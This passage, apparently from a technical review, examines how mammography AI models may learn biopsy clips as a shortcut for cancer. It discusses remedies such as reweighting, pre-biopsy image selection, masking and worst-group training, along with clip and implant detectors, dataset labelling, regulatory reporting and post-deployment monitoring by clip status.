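| Type of surgery planned | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

When field strength was the shortcut, the networks classified slices from the weaker scanners as containing a tumour and slices from the stronger ones as tumour-free. Each patient's slices all came from the same scanner, so in the test set this rule could not separate her tumour slices from her tumour-free ones. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern. The networks detected the difference between the two kinds of scan even though people cannot tell them apart by eye.

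All five features predicted the training label perfectly, but only field strength and orientation dominated the networks' decisions. This is probably because those two are easy to detect in a single slice, while menopausal status or the planned operation is hard. A clip is also easy to detect if the image has enough resolution.

Reviewers of the paper by Won and colleagues criticised its differing sample sizes and lack of statistical analysis, which weaken the comparison between features. The ethnicity experiment had only 4,974 training images, compared with 19,252 for the baseline in the table, so its lower test accuracy could partly come from having less data. The experiments also used a perfect link between feature and label, which is an extreme case. With a clip whose likelihood ratio is 6, a network still has to use the tissue to classify many cancers and non-cancers correctly.

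### Drains compared with biopsy clips

Clips can acquire their link with cancer in more than one of these ways.

| What creates the link | Other images | Mammograms | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Chest drain | Clip left in place during chemotherapy before surgery | Patients not yet treated, or already cured |
| Clinical suspicion | Ink on the skin, heart-monitor leads | New clip, triangular skin marker | People without symptoms |
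| Workflow | Portable scanner | Diagnostic exam | Clinics that see only one kind of patient |
| Data pooling | Hospital token, source of COVID-19 images | Clips that are more common at one source | Any single hospital |

Chest drains show that a network can learn to rely on a device with a likelihood ratio of about 6, so it could plausibly do the same with clips. However, the size of the effect for drains does not apply to clips. A drain runs across a large part of the chest and remains visible when the X-ray is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, as Zech and colleagues did, whereas a small clip would almost vanish. A clip can also raise a cancer score because it resembles a calcification, whereas a drain looks nothing like a collapsed lung.

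Chest drains and biopsy clips also differ in how long they stay in the body. Doctors remove a drain once the lung has recovered, so a drain indicates current or recent disease at any hospital. The main danger is that a model relying on drains will miss an untreated pneumothorax. A clip can remain for decades after a benign biopsy, so the more obvious danger at screening is a false alarm.

Clips could also cause a model to miss disease. If it learned to recognise cancers partly by their clips, it could be less sensitive to cancers without one, which were the large majority at Johns Hopkins. Transpara's results there cannot show whether it lost sensitivity this way, because there is no version trained without clips to compare it with.

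*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a design that could measure both effects. The researchers built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain and most of the other images did not. Their test sets had equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease. A similar study of clips would compare a model trained on images where clips are more common in cancers with one trained on images where clips are equally common in cancers and non-cancers. If the first model had a higher false positive rate in women with clips and a lower sensitivity in women without them, the differences would be attributable to the link between clips and cancer in its training data.

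The test would need accurate clip labels. To label drains in one of their two datasets, the researchers trained a classifier that had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 images, and discarded every image on which it was uncertain. Discarding uncertain images in a clip study might remove those with small or faint clips and keep those with clips the cancer model can detect most easily, so radiologists would need to label at least the test set by eye.

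## Ways to reduce reliance and what they cost

The simplest way to stop a model from learning that clips predict cancer is to delete every training image that shows one. But at least one in ten women screened at Johns Hopkins had a clip, so a model trained this way would regularly encounter clips in use without having been trained on any. The alternative is to keep clips in the training set and make them equally common among cancers and non-cancers. The model is then trained on images with clips, but the presence of a clip doesn't help it predict cancer.

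Ambinder and colleagues suggest that vendors add more women with clips or past surgery to their training sets. They note that most validation studies used either collections enriched with cancers or screening groups without clips or past surgery. Goldring and colleagues advise developers either to remove images with implants or devices or to create a separate training subset for them.

Developers who keep clips in the training images need non-cancer mammograms taken just after a benign biopsy as well as screening exams from years later, with enough follow-up to confirm that the woman has no cancer. If the non-cancer images showed only old clips, the model could still learn to associate fresh clips with cancer.

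The table shows three remedies applied to the invented training set from earlier, in which 30% of 1,000 cancer images and 5% of 9,000 non-cancer images show a clip.

| | Cancers with a clip | Cancers without a clip | Likelihood ratio of a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 700 | 6 |
| Delete every image with a clip | 0 | 700 | No clips left |
| Delete images taken after the cancer biopsy | 37 | 700 | 1 |
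| Reweight the images | 75 (weighted) | 925 (weighted) | 1 |

### Using only images from before the biopsy

To apply the date rule in the third row, a developer links each image to the biopsy that determined its label and drops the image if it was taken after that biopsy. The same rule should apply to benign biopsies. Images showing clips from earlier biopsies stay in the training set, where these clips are about equally common in both classes.

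In the invented set, this removes 263 of the 1,000 cancer images. The real loss may be smaller, because many of these women also have the screening exam that led to the biopsy, which the developer can use instead. A referral hospital may not have that exam if the woman had her biopsy elsewhere.

The date rule also removes nearly all images with fresh clips and haematomas, so the model would be poorly suited to assessing women awaiting surgery, though this matters little for a screening tool.

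Tsue and colleagues tested a crude remedy on mammograms by excluding diagnostic exams, which removed 42% of the cancers from their training data. For future work, they propose remedies that would keep those cancers, such as selecting exams by biopsy date, since many diagnostic exams come before the biopsy.

### Balancing clips across the labels

A developer who wants to keep every image can give each one a weight in the loss function:

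weight = (share of images with that clip status × share with that label) / share with both.

In the invented set, 7.5% of images have a clip, 10% show cancer and 3% have both. Cancer images with a clip therefore get a weight of 0.075 × 0.10 / 0.03 = 0.25, and non-cancer images with a clip get 1.5. After weighting, clips make up 7.5% of each class. Sampling images in proportion to these weights has the same effect on average.

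Uneven weights make training noisier. The 1,000 weighted cancers carry about as much information as 806 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. That is still more than the 700 left after deleting every image with a clip.

Balancing works only for recorded attributes. If the developer records only whether a clip is present, fresh clips could still be more common among the cancers and old clips among the non-cancers. The network could then use the haematoma or swollen gel around a fresh clip to predict cancer. Also balancing for clip age, hospital, scanner and exam type would divide the images into many small groups, some with hardly any cancers.

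Tsue and colleagues balanced the source hospitals, which greatly reduced the hospital bias. However, the scanner became easier to identify from the cancer model's features (the AUC rose from 0.669 to 0.723). This is a good reason to check the other attributes after balancing one, although it does not show that the model relied more on the scanner.

### Masking, filling in or adding clips

Masking replaces the clip's pixels with a uniform patch, while inpainting fills the area with artificial tissue. Both require the developer to outline every clip and make the same change in training and in clinical use. If clips were masked only in training, clinical images would still contain clips, which the model had not been trained on.

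Editing clips out of images can create a new shortcut. If 30% of cancers and 5% of non-cancers have a grey patch in place of a clip, the patch has a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as the clip had. Adding similar patches to images that had no clip, mostly non-cancers, would remove the association. Inpainting leaves a less obvious trace, but a network may still detect it.

Masking a clip can also hide calcifications beside it, which may be the only visible sign of a cancer. A tighter mask hides less tissue but leaves more of the clip's effects on the image. Schnitzler and colleagues describe one such effect in tomosynthesis, the "slinky artifact", a row of dark ripples around dense metal. Erasing only the metal would leave the ripples.

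Tsue and colleagues did not also train their cancer model on images with the view markers left in, so their results do not show how much erasing the markers helped.

Developers could instead add artificial clips at random to both classes. If they added one to 30% of the images without a clip, 51% of cancers and 33.5% of non-cancers would have clips. The likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to about 1.5, and the model would have many more examples of clips. Adding clips only to non-cancers could bring the ratio down to 1, but the network might then learn to treat artificial clips as a sign that there is no cancer. Artificial clips can also cover a lesion, and they lack the scar that usually surrounds a real one.

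### Training for the worst-performing group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group can do badly without affecting the total much. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest. For clips, the groups would be cancers and non-cancers, each with and without a clip. Training repeats three steps:

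1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
2. Increase the weight of the groups with the highest losses.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss.

After ordinary training, the earlier example model, which can detect only whether a clip is present, gives a score of 0.40 with a clip and 0.076 without one. Its loss is 2.58 for cancers without a clip, 0.92 for cancers with one, 0.51 for non-cancers with one and 0.08 for non-cancers without one. Worst-group training would stop the model from using the clip by moving both scores to 0.5, where the loss is 0.69 in all four groups. Any other score would increase the loss in at least one group.

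The average loss in this example rises from 0.298 to 0.69, and the scores no longer match the real risk of cancer. A full network can also use the tissue, so its loss should rise less, but its scores would still need recalibrating. The method needs a clip label for every training image, and it can overfit a group with few images. It may also focus training on a group whose cancers are invisible on mammograms, where more training cannot help. Tsue and colleagues did not test the method, and they leave to future studies methods that don't need a list of known attributes.

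### Comparing with earlier mammograms

As a second remedy, Ambinder and colleagues suggest software that compares an exam with earlier ones. The clips and scar in their three false-positive examples had not changed since earlier exams, so such software might have given them lower scores.

Newer versions of Transpara can compare a mammogram with earlier exams, and Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* describes another tool that accepts earlier exams as an optional input. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* reports that DeepHealth has added the comparison to its Mammo Dx tool. Neither page gives results for women with clips, so the benefit for them is unproven.

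Comparing an exam with earlier ones helps least at the first screening after a biopsy. The previous screening exam usually shows neither the clip nor the scar, so both look new. Giving the software the post-procedure mammogram would help, but that exam often uses different views. Some women have no earlier images, or had them taken at another hospital. A change of scanner or image processing between exams could also look like a change in the breast, and a slow-growing cancer could look stable.

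### How well software finds clips

Schnitzler and colleagues' clip detector is a U-Net, a neural network that labels each pixel of a 512 by 512 image as background, surgical clip or calcification. They trained it on 922 images and validated it on another 394. The 85 test images came from 50 patients at several institutions, with scanners from three manufacturers. Two radiologists both annotated 39 of these images.

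On those 39 images, the network found clips about as well as a radiologist but produced about twice as many false positives. It found 38 of the 44 clips marked by the first radiologist and 37 of the 41 marked by the second. It also marked 17 spots that the first radiologist had not marked and 20 that the second had not. By comparison, the second radiologist found 37 of the first's 43 clips and marked 9 other spots.

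The paper's accuracy figures for clips, 87% and 88%, look better than this because correctly labelled calcifications count as true negatives. The abstract also gives 17.4% as the share of calcifications that the network mistook for clips, which is higher than either rate in the results section.

All the images came from women with calcifications or signs of past surgery, so the test does not show how often the network would report a clip in an ordinary breast. Schnitzler and colleagues expect the network to detect biopsy clips as well, but they give no separate results for them and warn that differences between brands could reduce its accuracy.

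The detector is meant to identify women who might need an ultrasound and to exclude operated breasts from image-quality checks. A false alarm does little harm in either use. If another program used the output to erase clips or suppress cancer marks, a false alarm could hide malignant calcifications.

### Four implant detectors

Ishwar and colleagues compared four implant detectors on 1,000 hand-checked images from EMBED, about half of which showed an implant. Two detectors added a simple classifier to an existing network, either Mammo-CLIP or RAD-DINO (the latter trained only on chest X-rays). The other two were ResNet18, a standard image network, and ResNetLite, a much smaller version. The last column of the table was calculated for a collection in which 2.8% of images show an implant, as in EMBED as a whole.

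| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Parameters | Flagged images that show an implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.999 | 97.2% | 99.8% | 28 million | 93% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.999 | 98.0% | 99.8% | 87 million | 93% |
| ResNet18 | 0.994 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 11 million | 88% |
| ResNetLite | 0.993 | 96.4% | 98.8% | 0.15 million | 70% |

The specificities in the last column are based on very few false alarms (99.8% means about one in 500 images), so they could change noticeably in a larger test. Errors were most common in extremely dense breasts. All four detectors took less than half a second per image, fast enough to check an exam before a cancer model scores it.

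Implants are easier to detect than clips because they are large and seldom resemble anything else in the breast. Ishwar and colleagues did not test a cancer model, and detecting an implant or a clip does not make the cancer score for that image more reliable. A clip detector is useful only if someone decides what to do when it finds a clip.

### Warnings, exclusions and separate thresholds

Ishwar and colleagues suggest that developers could exclude women with implants from scoring by a cancer model, or build a separate model for them. Excluding a larger group leaves more women without an AI score. At Johns Hopkins, excluding everyone with a clip or past surgery would leave out 21% of women, including 41 of the 205 with cancer.

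A warning leaves the score unchanged and adds guidance on how to interpret it. Radiologists can already see most clips, so "clip present" adds little. A more useful warning would state how often an elevated score means cancer in women with clips, which was about 5% at Johns Hopkins, compared with 14% in the reference group. Radiologists may then start to dismiss these scores, even though a woman with a clip and an elevated score was about six times as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the clip group.

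The hospital could instead set a higher threshold for women with clips. The Johns Hopkins results allow a rough estimate of the cost. If scores are normally distributed, the two published thresholds imply that in the clip group

sensitivity = Φ(1.34 + 1.03 Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)).

Lowering the false positive rate from 6.2% to the reference group's 2.7% would reduce sensitivity at the elevated threshold from 40% to about 26%. Over the seven months of the study, about 88 fewer women would have had a false elevated score, but about 3 of the 20 cancers would have dropped from elevated to intermediate. Those women could still be recalled, since a radiologist reads every exam. The estimated loss of sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on so few cancers.

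Using an automatic clip detector to choose the threshold adds errors. Suppose the detector finds 90% of clips and wrongly reports a clip in 5% of exams without one. If 10.2% of women have clips, about a third of the exams it flags would have no clip. In some of those, the detector would have mistaken calcifications, a possible sign of cancer, for a clip, and the higher threshold would make the cancer model less sensitive to them. Taking clip status from the biopsy record would avoid this error, although the record may omit biopsies done at other hospitals.

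### What datasets should record

Most of these remedies need information that datasets rarely contain. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* notes that public mammography datasets typically have no labels for these artefacts. Goldring and colleagues compare nine datasets on 18 attributes, including age, density and type of mass, but none covers clips, implants or other devices.

They propose recording three main groups of subcategories:

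- clinical: breast thickness under compression, density, type of cancer or benign finding, age and ethnicity
- technical: scanner, paddle, dose, software version and processing settings
- screening process: the number and type of views

They also add categories for implants and for medical devices, including clips and markers. If a category has too few images for training or testing, they want developers to state which groups the model is valid for.

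Existing image tags are a poor substitute. Only 40.9% of the images in which Goldring and colleagues found an implant or bright device had the breast implant tag, so a search by tag would miss most of them. This figure does not measure the tag's error rate, because some of the untagged images may show only a pacemaker, which the tag does not cover.

The remedies described here require more detail than a "clip present" label. A dataset also needs the date and result of each biopsy, the type and number of clips, and any later surgery, to distinguish a fresh clip in a proven cancer from an old clip in healthy tissue. It should also state whether the clip labels came from biopsy records, report keywords, a detector or a person checking the images.

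Collecting more detail requires staff to check records and makes the groups smaller, but it also shows who is left out. Among 39,890 women in the British collection, 7.6% did not have exactly four images, so a model that requires the standard four views might exclude them. Some women have fewer images because they have had a breast removed.

### Regulatory summaries and reporting checklists

The US labelling rules for this type of software, which Innolitics' *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)* reproduces, require instructions for interpreting the output as well as the warnings described earlier. A manufacturer could use both to tell radiologists that an elevated score means something different in a woman with a clip. The rules do not list clips or past surgery among their examples of situations that call for a warning.

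Public summaries also need to describe how the test exams were chosen. According to Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.2* (2022), the product's main test included both screening and diagnostic exams. Combining the two can inflate AUC, so separate results for each type would be more informative. Tsue and colleagues also advise balancing cancer prevalence between sites when a regulatory trial depends on a combined AUC.

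Studies should report exclusions in the same detail. The Johns Hopkins study left out 2,871 exams with missing AI results, more than the number of women in its clip group. If the software failed more often on unusual breasts, the remaining exams would make it look better than it is. Reporting the exclusions by clip and surgery status would show whether this happened.

General checklists do not ensure that researchers check for reliance on clips. CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, includes items on how the data were selected and on analysis of the model's errors, but authors can complete both without examining clips.

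Results for women who have had breast surgery also need separate reporting. RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* describes a South Korean study of women with one breast removed. The AI found more cancers than radiologists did but also produced more false positives. An average over all women would hide this trade-off because few have had a mastectomy.

### Monitoring results by clip status

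A hospital can test the software on its own past exams before introducing it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* describes a test of Transpara 1.7.4-A on four groups of 200 past screening exams, in a population that included many women with a personal history of breast cancer. Such a test can expose local problems, but 200 cancer-free exams might include only about 20 with a clip. At the Johns Hopkins rate, only about one of those 20 would be a false positive at the elevated threshold. A test for clips would need to deliberately include more women who have them.

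Once the software is in use, the quickest way to check for reliance on clips is to compare the share of exams with an elevated score in women with and without them. This needs no follow-up, and because cancer is rare, each share is close to the false positive rate. At Johns Hopkins, the share was 6.5% with clips and 3.1% without. If 3.1% is taken as the expected rate, about 260 women with clips would be enough to detect that difference (5% significance, 80% power). Johns Hopkins screened that many in about three weeks, while a hospital with 5,000 exams a year and the same share of women with clips would need about six months.

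Changes in sensitivity take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 49% to 40% would require about 220 cancers in women with clips, which would take more than six years of exams at Johns Hopkins to collect. Hospitals could pool their counts, as long as they kept results separate by site and software version.

After a year of follow-up, the hospital can add positive predictive value and the share of cancers that the software marked in the right place to the comparison. It should also record recalls and biopsies by clip status, to show whether higher scores lead to more of them. When the software or scanner changes, the hospital needs to restart the comparison, because an average across the change could hide a sudden rise in false positives.
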